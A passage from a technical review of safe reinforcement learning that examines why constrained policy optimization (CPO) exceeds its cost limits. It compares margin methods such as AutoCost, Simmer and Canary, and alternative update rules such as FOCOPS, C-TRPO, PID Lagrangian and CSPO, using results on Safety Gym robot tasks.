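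A third version of the cost also gave the robot credit for moving away from hazards, and it failed to bring the violations to zero. He et al. point out that the cost could then be negative, which makes a limit of zero meaningless. When this cost is summed over an episode, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the distance to the nearest hazard at the start minus the distance at the end. A robot could therefore drive through every hazard and still meet the limit if it finished far enough away.

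They then automated the design. AutoCost adds the output of a tiny neural network, with one hidden layer of four units and 41 parameters in all, to the original cost. The network's inputs come only from sensors that detect the unsafe objects. The search works as follows:

1. Generate 50 networks at random.
2. Train CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each one, and average the real cost of the two trained policies.
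3. Keep the five networks with the lowest cost. If more than five reach zero, keep those with the highest reward.
4. Create the next generation by adding noise to the parameters of the survivors or rescaling them, and repeat.

He and colleagues ran the search on a single task, in which the point robot moves to goals among hazards. Each generation takes 100 training runs. No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but a growing number did in later generations. They then selected the network with the highest reward among those with zero violations and tested it elsewhere, with a cost limit of zero and five seeds per method.

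| Test | CPO with the evolved cost | PPO-Lagrangian with the evolved cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, other tasks and obstacles | Zero violations | Zero violations |
| Car | Zero violations | Zero violations |
| Doggo | No meaningful reward | Zero violations |

On the point robot's tasks, neither method reached zero violations without the evolved cost, but the evolved cost reduced the reward of both. On Doggo, CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the evolved cost, so there was no useful behavior to make safe.

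A map of the evolved cost shows that it is high around the edge of a hazard, so it acts as a spatial safety margin. He et al. compared it with margins set by hand. A margin three times the basic size also led to zero violations for both methods, but with much less reward. With only the evolved cost, the robots violated the constraint far less than with only the original cost, but they did not stop entirely.

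The evolved cost also keeps CPO's constraint gap positive at every update, as a limit of $-1$ does. The network uses a sigmoid to keep its output from going negative, and a sigmoid is always above zero. The total of real and evolved cost therefore never reached the limit of zero in training, even though the real cost quickly fell to zero. The likely advantage of the evolved cost is that it still varies from place to place when the real cost is zero, so the cost gradient keeps pointing away from hazards.

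### Fixed, learned and scheduled margins

A fixed margin $m$ replaces the limit $d$ with $d - m$. If CPO always exceeds its limit by the same amount, a margin of that size removes the violation. In the earlier example of noisy gradients, the cost settled at 28, 41 and 53 for a limit of 25, depending on the size of the network and the batch. The excess in that model doesn't depend on the limit, so the necessary margins are 3, 16 and 28, and the last would require a limit of $-3$. In practice the excess would probably shrink as the policy became safer, but the example shows that a margin can use up the whole limit if the errors are large.

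The designer does not know the excess in advance, but can let the algorithm learn the margin from past violations:

$$m_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; m_k + \alpha_m\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right).$$

This is the update rule for a Lagrangian penalty weight, applied to the limit instead. Suppose the limit is 25 and each update leaves the true cost 5 above its target. With $\alpha_m = 0.05$, the margin grows until it reaches 5 and the true cost is 25, and the excess over the limit halves about every 14 updates. The 333 updates used to train the simpler Safety Gym robots in 2019 are enough for this. The learned margin gives CPO a memory of past violations, which it otherwise lacks. But it also adds a learning rate, and a high rate combined with a delayed cost average could make the cost oscillate.

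Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, propose Simmer, a method that starts with a strict limit and raises it toward the real one on a schedule. They had observed that stricter limits usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training, and they suggest that a policy under a strict limit can quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe.

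One version of Simmer adjusts the limit with a PI controller, a standard engineering tool that reacts to the current error and to the sum of recent errors. At each epoch, the error $e_k$ is the scheduled limit minus the measured cost, and the next limit is

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \text{clip}\Big(K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_i e_i\Big),$$

where the sum covers a window of recent epochs, $K_p$ and $K_i$ are gains that the designer chooses, and "clip" restricts the change per epoch to a fixed maximum. If the robot costs more than the schedule allows, the limit falls.

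Another version learns by trial and error whether to raise, lower or keep the limit. It earns a reward of 2 for lowering the limit after a clear violation or for raising it when the cost is well below the limit.

Simmer also adds the remaining budget to the policy's input. Sootla and colleagues illustrate why with two safe routes that cross midway through a hazard. A robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed its budget, and its policy can prevent this only if its input reflects the cost already incurred.

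They report that Simmer can make training safer and more stable, but they applied the schedule to PPO-based methods and used CPO only for comparison. With CPO, a strict early limit could leave the policy in recovery before it has learned to earn any reward. A schedule that only rises also does not correct a persistent excess. It gives the policy a margin early in training, when behavior changes fastest, and removes it by the end, when a persistent prediction error would push the cost over the limit again. The PI controller could correct such an error because it keeps lowering the limit while the cost is too high.

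### Margins sized by variance

A margin can also depend on how much the episode cost varies. Canary, the method in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, keeps CPO's trust region but limits the probability that an episode costs more than $\ell$ to at most $\varepsilon$. This is a stricter kind of requirement than a limit on the average cost. Canary derives its margin from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any $x > 0$:

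$$P(C - \mu \ge x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}.$$

Setting $x = \ell - \mu$ and requiring the right side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mu \le \ell - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least 7 standard deviations below $\ell$. If $\ell$ is 100 and $\sigma$ is 10, the average may be at most 30. An average of 79 would be enough if costs were normally distributed. But a policy that costs 28.6 in 98 percent of episodes and 100 in the other 2 percent has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and it reaches 100 as often as the inequality allows. A rule based only on the mean and variance therefore can't allow a higher average and still cover every distribution.

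Under a normal distribution, the chance of Canary's final policies exceeding the limit on the navigation task would be less than one in a million. The measured rate was about 30,000 times higher.

The experiments used 30 seeds per method on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a quadruped has to run on a limited battery. PointGoal is a new version of the Safety-Gymnasium task, and IcyLake is a small grid with slippery tiles. Each task allowed at most 2 percent of episodes to exceed the limit $\ell$. CPO's cost here was 1 for an episode that exceeded $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.02. The table shows averages over the second half of training.

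| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes over $\ell$, CPO | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Episodes over $\ell$, Canary | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Seeds that met the 2% target, CPO | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Seeds that met the 2% target, Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Reward, CPO | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Reward, Canary | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

CPO's results across seeds are useful evidence about its violations in general. If its cost only scattered around the limit, about half the seeds should have met the target. Only 2 of 90 did, so the excess was systematic. The setting is unusually hard for CPO, however, because a cost that occurs in one episode in 50 gives it very little to learn from. In a batch of 100 episodes, a policy at the target would produce about two high-cost episodes, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the relative variance of this estimate grows as the target gets stricter.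 Canary's estimate avoids this problem if most episodes have some cost, because it uses the cost of every episode.

Canary did not meet its own constraint either. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended with an average cost too close to $\ell$ to satisfy the Cantelli condition, and most seeds met the 2 percent target only because that condition is stricter than necessary. AutoCost shows the same pattern, in which the optimizer violates the constraint it was given but the margin is large enough to make up for the violation.

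The margin reduced Canary's reward to 40 percent of CPO's on EcoAnt, 33 percent on PointGoal and 70 percent on IcyLake. A competing method uses a less conservative condition, limiting the average cost of the worst 2 percent of episodes. On PointGoal, it met the target as often as Canary and earned a reward of 6.4, compared with Canary's 4.0. However, it met the target in none of the seeds on EcoAnt and in only 53 percent on IcyLake.

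Canary limits the chance of a high-cost episode, so its results don't show how well a variance-based margin would enforce a limit on average cost. The inequality can still be applied to the measured average. In the earlier example of 30 episodes, the standard error was 5.5, so a margin of three standard errors is 16.5 and lowers the limit from 25 to 8.5. A policy whose true average cost is above 25 then appears to meet the tightened limit at most 10 percent of the time. If the measured average is roughly normal, a margin of 7 is enough for the same 10 percent bound. Either margin protects only against noise in the constraint gap, and systematic error in the predicted effect of an update requires an additional margin.

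### When a shrinking margin gives zero violation

In theory, a margin that shrinks at the right rate can prevent every violation and still lose almost no reward in the long run. Suppose update $k$ has to meet the limit $d - m_k$, and the new policy's true cost exceeds that limit by at most $e_k$. Setting $m_k = e_k$ then keeps the true cost at or below $d$ at every update. The 2017 theorem gives such a bound for a single update, and the bound grows with the square root of the trust-region radius. If the radius shrinks toward zero over training, so does the margin, and the final policy can approach the best one that the real limit allows.

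This argument needs several assumptions:

- The algorithm has exact averages and solves each constrained problem exactly.
- It knows an upper bound on $\epsilon_k$, the largest average cost advantage in any state, before it takes the step.
- Some policy inside the trust region meets the tightened limit.
- The radius shrinks slowly enough for the policy to keep improving.

With the 2017 settings, even an $\epsilon_k$ of 0.01 gives a margin of 56, about 11 times the Safety Gym limit converted to discounted cost. Reducing the margin to 1 would require steps as short as those of the safer update that Achiam and colleagues abandoned.

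A similar argument applies to sampling errors. If an algorithm keeps all its data, the error in its estimates falls as one over the square root of the amount collected, so the margin can shrink at that rate. A margin of $5.5/\sqrt{k}$ at update $k$ falls to 0.55 after 100 updates and averages about 1 over that period. Algorithms for finitely many states can reuse old data in this way because they estimate how the environment works, which doesn't change when the policy does. CPO instead estimates the cost of its current policy and discards the batch after each update. Its standard error, and therefore the margin it needs, is as large at the end of training as at the start unless the batches grow or the policy's costs become less variable.

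At least one policy must also meet the tightened limit. Suppose the safest policy's cost is $\zeta$ below the real limit and the margin is $m$. A designer can then meet the tightened limit by running the safest policy in a fraction $m/\zeta$ of episodes and the best policy permitted under the real limit in the rest. This lowers the reward by at most a fraction $m/\zeta$ of the maximum. If the real limit is 5 in discounted cost and a policy with no cost exists, a margin of 1 lowers the reward by at most 20 percent of the maximum. If the safest policy has a cost of 4, the same margin leaves only that policy.

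### Choosing the margin

The original argument for constraints was that they free the designer from tuning penalties. Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because the designer cannot tell, before training, which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. Margins have the same problem, because the right one depends on the errors a particular algorithm makes on a particular task, which the designer can only find out by running it.

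Achiam and colleagues needed a shaping weight 100 times smaller on Ant-Gather than on the Circle tasks. In AutoCost's experiments, tightening the limit from $-0.1$ to $-1.0$ took CPO from almost no violations to none, but greatly reduced its reward. The evolved cost required a search with 100 training runs per generation, and Simmer has two gains and a schedule to tune. Canary leaves the least to tune of these methods, since the designer specifies the acceptable probability and the inequality sets the margin, but that margin is larger than most cost distributions require.

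Penalties that act before a violation involve a similar choice. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic barrier, which raises the penalty as the cost approaches the limit from below. The effective penalty weight is $1/(\tau x)$, where $x$ is the remaining distance to the limit and $\tau$ is a constant that the designer sets. If the task needs a weight of 2, the policy settles at a distance of $1/(2\tau)$ from the limit, so choosing $\tau$ also sets a margin.

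A margin is still easier to choose than a penalty weight because it has the same units as the limit. If CPO settles at a cost of 33 with a limit of 25, a margin of 8 is a reasonable first guess. A penalty weight of 5 has to be tried before its effect on the cost is known.

A researcher could run CPO on one task with limits of 25, 20, 15 and 10 and measure how far above its limit each run's cost settles. If the excess is about the same at every limit, a fixed margin is enough. If it shrinks in proportion to the limit, cost shaping fits better, since its margin grows with the number of dangerous visits. If the excess varies irregularly between limits or differs widely between seeds, no margin chosen in advance will be reliable, and the update rule itself has to change.

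## What happened when the update rule was changed

Since 2020, researchers have published many replacements for CPO's update, each removing or altering a suspected source of error. Removing the Taylor approximations and the matrix inverse did not reliably lower the cost. Most of the methods that stayed closer to the limit slow the policy's approach to it or keep a record of past violations. Every replacement changed several things at once, so an improvement over CPO does not show which error caused CPO's violations.

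### Updates without the Taylor approximations

FOCOPS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids both the Taylor approximations and the inverse of $H$. It first solves CPO's constrained problem over all possible policies, whether or not the network can represent them. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\, \exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

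where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and $\lambda$ controls how far $\pi^*$ moves from the current policy. Gradient descent then trains the network to match $\pi^*$ as closely as it can.

The exact values of $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are impractical to compute, so FOCOPS keeps $\lambda$ fixed and adjusts $\nu$ with the Lagrangian rule. The value of $\nu$ therefore depends on past violations, which CPO does not keep track of. FOCOPS also skips any recorded state in which the KL divergence already exceeds $\delta$, whereas CPO limits only the average KL divergence across states.

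Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots under a speed limit, with ten seeds per method. CPO stayed 1 to 21 percent under the cost limit on all six tasks, so there was no violation for FOCOPS to remove. FOCOPS slightly exceeded the limit on two tasks, but its reward was 10 to 139 percent higher than CPO's.

Navigation tasks are a better test. Belouadah and colleagues ran both methods on the Goal tasks with a cost limit of 25. FOCOPS had a cost of 30.8 for Point and 31.0 for Car, about 4 more than CPO on each, and earned less reward on both. Its fixed $\lambda$ may have suited these tasks badly, but the results don't suggest that the Taylor approximations or the conjugate gradient method kept CPO above its limit.

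CUP, the method of Yang and colleagues, updates the policy to increase reward and then moves it back toward policies that meet the constraint, using gradient descent for both steps and a learned penalty weight. Its constraint also includes a penalty on the square root of the KL divergence, as in the safer update that Achiam and colleagues derived in 2017 and then dropped. The designer chooses the size of this penalty, which can be far smaller than the theory requires.

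With ten seeds per method, CUP met the cost limit on all five simulated running tasks in its paper, and CPO exceeded it on three. In the FOCOPS paper, CPO met nearly the same limits on those three tasks.

| Task | Limit | CPO's cost in the FOCOPS paper | CPO's cost in the CUP paper | CUP's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 100.3 | 120.8 | 99.1 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 15.8 | 26.1 | 19.9 |

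The CPO results in the FOCOPS and CUP papers differ about as much as CUP's results differ from the worse of the two. On Humanoid, CPO's return was 3,953 in the FOCOPS paper and 327 in the CUP paper, so the training runs were clearly not equivalent. CUP's advantage may therefore come as much from a weak baseline as from its update rule.

A method that keeps the gradients but adds the curvature of the cost would test linearization more directly. Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, tried this in a short student abstract. While the cost is under the limit, CAPO follows the reward gradient $g$ and predicts the effect on cost with a second-order approximation, $b^T g + \tfrac{1}{2} g^T M g$, where $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. If the prediction is positive, CAPO multiplies the step by

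$$k = -\frac{2\, b^T g}{g^T M g},$$

which makes the predicted change in cost zero, and it caps $k$ at 1. Above the limit, it follows only the cost gradient.

On the one task tested, PointGoal1, CAPO broke the cost limit less often than CPO and earned less reward. The formula may explain part of the lost reward, because when reward and cost rise together and the cost curves upward, $k$ is negative and the policy moves against the reward gradient. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much linearization error matters.

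### A trust region that resists the limit

C-TRPO, the 2024 method of Milosevic and colleagues, builds the cost limit into the trust region. Let $h = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the current policy's headroom, and let $x$ be the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts for a new policy. While $h$ is positive, the new policy has to satisfy

$$\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_k) + \beta\left[x - (h - x)\log\frac{h}{h-x}\right] \le \delta.$$

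The term in brackets is a barrier that is zero at $x = 0$, grows as the predicted cost approaches the limit, and is infinite for any policy predicted to exceed the limit. In the ideal version, the barrier uses the new policy's true cost, so the trust region contains only safe policies. The practical version has to use the surrogate cost, and its worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's.

The effect on a step is easiest to see from a quadratic approximation, in which the barrier is $x^2/2h$. The policy then moves along $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, as in CPO, with the weight

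$$\nu = \frac{\beta r}{h + \beta s},$$

where $r = g^T H^{-1} b$ and $s = b^T H^{-1} b$. CPO's weight is zero until the limit restricts the step. C-TRPO's weight is positive whenever reward and cost conflict, and it grows as the headroom shrinks.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the current cost is 20. With the values from the earlier noise example ($s = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a cosine of 0.5 between the gradients) and $\beta = 1$, CPO's step has a predicted cost of 25 and C-TRPO's about 22. When the current cost is already at the limit, both methods use $\nu = r/s$ and predict no change in cost, so an error in the surrogate can push either one over the limit.

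The strength of this barrier depends on the units of cost. Measuring cost per episode instead of per step multiplies the term in brackets by 1,000, while the KL divergence stays the same. Setting $\beta = 1$ can therefore produce a strong barrier in one program and a negligible one in another.

C-TRPO also changes the update when the cost is above the limit. CPO ignores reward only if one update cannot bring the predicted cost back to the limit. C-TRPO ignores reward whenever the measured cost is over the limit, and continues to do so until the cost falls to a chosen fraction of the limit. Milosevic and colleagues used 0.8, so with a limit of 25, the cost had to fall to 20.

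This recovery rule can matter more than the barrier. In the earlier example, every update leaves the cost 5 higher than predicted, so CPO stays at 30. Suppose a recovery step is predicted to lower the cost by 20 but lowers it by only 15.

| Barrier below the limit | Full recovery above the limit | Where the cost settles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | 30 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 30 |
| No | Yes | Alternates between 15 and 30 | 22.5 |
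| Yes | Yes | Cycles through about 14, 23 and 29 | 22 |

The barrier has no effect once the policy exceeds the cost limit. Smaller recovery steps would also make the 0.8 rule important, because it stops the policy from returning to reward maximization as soon as it is barely safe. Milosevic and colleagues report ablations suggesting that both the barrier and the recovery rule contribute, and they attribute the improvement over CPO to slower and less frequent oscillations around the limit.

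Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, replaced the hard constraint with a penalty. Their method, C3PO, adds

$$\kappa \max\left(0,\; x - \min(h,\, wh)\right)$$

to the loss of PPO, with $w = 0.05$. If the cost is 5 under the limit, the penalty starts at a predicted rise of 0.25. If the cost is 5 over the limit, the penalty applies until the predicted cost has fallen by 5. C3PO needs no conjugate gradient method and has no separate recovery step. But its penalty weight $\kappa$ follows a preset schedule and does not respond to violations. If an extra unit of cost earns more reward than $\kappa$ takes away, the policy stays over the limit.

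### Overshoot as a control problem

The standard Lagrangian rule has its own source of overshoot, because it responds only to the sum of past violations. The penalty weight keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it is highest when the cost gets back to the limit. The weight then pushes the cost far below the limit before the weight has had time to fall. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treated the penalty weight as the input to a control system.

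Their remedy is a standard controller with three terms:

$$\nu_k = \max\left(0,\; K_P\, c_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\right).$$

$c_k$ is the current constraint gap, and $I_k$ is the running sum of past gaps, kept at or above zero. The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, responds to the current gap. The integral term, with gain $K_I$, is the old Lagrangian rule. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, responds to a rising cost, even when it is still under the limit.

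Suppose that pursuing reward raises the episode cost by 4 per update, and each unit of penalty weight lowers it by 4 per update. The cost starts at its limit of 25, and the weight starts at zero. With $K_I = 0.01$ and no other term, the cost swings indefinitely between about 5 and 45, completing a cycle every 31 updates. Adding $K_P = 0.1$ makes the cost peak at about 33 and return to 25 without falling below it.

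Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym with PPO. They added up the excess cost over all of training on four tasks, with four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced this total for every integral gain $K_I$ below 0.1. Without it, a high $K_I$ reduced the return, apparently because the penalty weight jumped between extremes. On the Button task for Doggo, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The main comparison was with the plain Lagrangian method, so these experiments do not measure an improvement over CPO.

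CPO's penalty weight behaves much like proportional control, because it depends only on the current gradients and the current gap between the cost and its limit. Under a constant disturbance, a proportional controller settles at a fixed distance from its target. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term in their controller to remove that offset.

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adds a different kind of proportional term to a learned weight:

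$$\nu_{\text{eff}} = \nu + \frac{\alpha \max(0, c)}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The extra term is sized to remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess cost. If the cost responds strongly to the policy's parameters, $\|b\|$ is large and the correction is smaller, which reduces the risk of overcorrecting. Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for velocity tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks.

### The methods side by side

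The 2025 C3PO paper and the CSPO paper each compare several of these methods with CPO at a cost limit of 25, with five seeds per task. The table gives the episode costs. The PID column shows results for the PPO version of the method.

| Source | Task | CPO | C-TRPO | C3PO | PID Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milosevic and colleagues | Four velocity tasks (average) | 22.5 | 13.8 | 9.9 | 22.9 | – |
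| Milosevic and colleagues | Button, Car | 33.5 | 34.0 | 53.4 | 23.8 | – |
| Milosevic and colleagues | Goal, Point | 28.2 | 23.3 | 37.9 | 21.8 | – |
| Milosevic and colleagues | Push, Point | 28.9 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 22.8 | – |
| Milosevic and colleagues | Circle, Racecar | 23.1 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 33.3 | – |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Button, Car | 33.3 | 34.8 | – | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Goal, Point | 26.9 | 24.8 | – | 25.1 | 23.7 |
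| Belouadah and colleagues | Goal, Car | 27.4 | 28.3 | – | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Button, Point | 25.0 | 28.9 | – | 24.0 | 24.4 |

C3PO removes the most machinery from CPO, yet its cost is far higher than CPO's on the Car Button and Point Goal tasks. Linearization and the conjugate gradient method are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of CPO's violations on those tasks, unless C3PO's fixed penalty introduced a larger error. The paper concludes that C3PO enforces the constraint more tightly, but this is based on an average over all eight tasks, which combines very low costs on velocity tasks with large violations on these two.

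C-TRPO clearly reduced the cost in its designers' experiments, mostly on velocity tasks, where CPO was already near or under the limit. In experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, C-TRPO had a higher cost than CPO on three of four navigation tasks. They ran the baselines in OmniSafe, where mismatched units in the CPO code appear to make it ignore reward whenever the cost is over the limit. If so, that version of CPO already had something close to C-TRPO's recovery rule, which left C-TRPO less room to improve on it.

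The PID method kept cost close to the limit on most navigation tasks but earned little reward. On the Goal task for Point, its return was 6.1 in one paper and 6.4 in the other, while CPO's was 20.4 and 22.6. The control rule probably didn't cause the low return, because OmniSafe's version of TRPO with a PID weight earned nearly as much as CPO on the same task.

CSPO has the strongest results, with an average cost under the limit on all nine of its tasks. Belouadah and colleagues argue that its gains over PPO-Lagrangian and APPO isolate the benefit of scaling the correction by the gradient. APPO adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian objective but does no such scaling. Their argument is reasonable for reward but weaker for violations, because APPO's costs were already 24.3, 25.0 and 25.2 on three of the navigation tasks. Most of the improvement over CPO in meeting the limit therefore does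 not require the scaling.

C3PO, CSPO and the PID method all build on PPO, which takes many small gradient steps and clips the ratio between the new and old action probabilities. For each recorded step, their cost objective uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped values, so the predicted cost is never lower than CPO's surrogate cost on the same data. This pessimism could lower the cost on its own, by offsetting the selection effect described earlier. Because these methods differ from CPO in the optimizer, the cost prediction and the penalty weight, comparing them with CPO doesn't show how much each change contributed.

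OmniSafe's TRPO method with a PID weight makes a cleaner comparison with CPO than any PPO-based method does, because it uses the same kind of trust region but sets the weight differently. Its much lower average cost on navigation tasks is therefore better evidence that the weight matters. However, the two programs also differ in their line search and recovery steps, and the CPO code has the faults described earlier.

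### When CPO gets stuck

With a cost limit of zero, CPO has the opposite problem and often becomes stuck at policies that cost little and do nothing useful. Kanwar and colleagues designed their method, SB-TRPO, to avoid this. It requires each update to achieve only a share $\beta$ of the largest fall in cost that the trust region allows, and uses the rest of the step for reward. It computes the best step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for cost, $\Delta_c$, and combines them as

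$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c,$$

with the smallest $\mu$ that achieves the required fall. They used $\beta = 0.75$. With $\beta = 1$ and a cost limit of zero, the ideal update is the same as CPO's, including its recovery steps.

The table compares the two methods on four of their eight tasks, with five seeds per method.

| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | SB-TRPO return | SB-TRPO cost |
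|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point (level 2) | −1.5 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 18 |
| Button, Point (level 2) | −3.2 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Circle, Car (level 2) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| Hopper (velocity) | 880 | 0.0 | 860 | 0.0003 |

SB-TRPO earned more reward than CPO on seven of the eight tasks, but also had a higher cost on seven. On the Goal task for Point, 68 percent of its episodes had no cost, compared with 86 percent of CPO's. Varying $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 on two tasks produced a nearly linear tradeoff between reward and safety. SB-TRPO used no critics, while the baselines kept theirs, so its gains cannot all be credited to the new update.

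CPO can get stuck and still violate its limit. Its cost of 9.3 on the Goal task would easily meet a limit of 25, but it was given a limit of zero. With a limit of 25, CPO is often under the limit, so it takes many steps that raise reward, and errors in their predicted cost push it over. A limit of zero leaves no slack for such steps.

How much reward this caution loses depends on the task. On Hopper, a slower run still earns reward, so CPO reached a return of 880 without any cost, about half of what it earned at a limit of 25. On the Goal tasks, its return was negative. C-TRPO does even worse with a limit of zero, because it has no room below the limit and its barrier rules out any predicted rise in cost. Its return on Hopper was 6.9.
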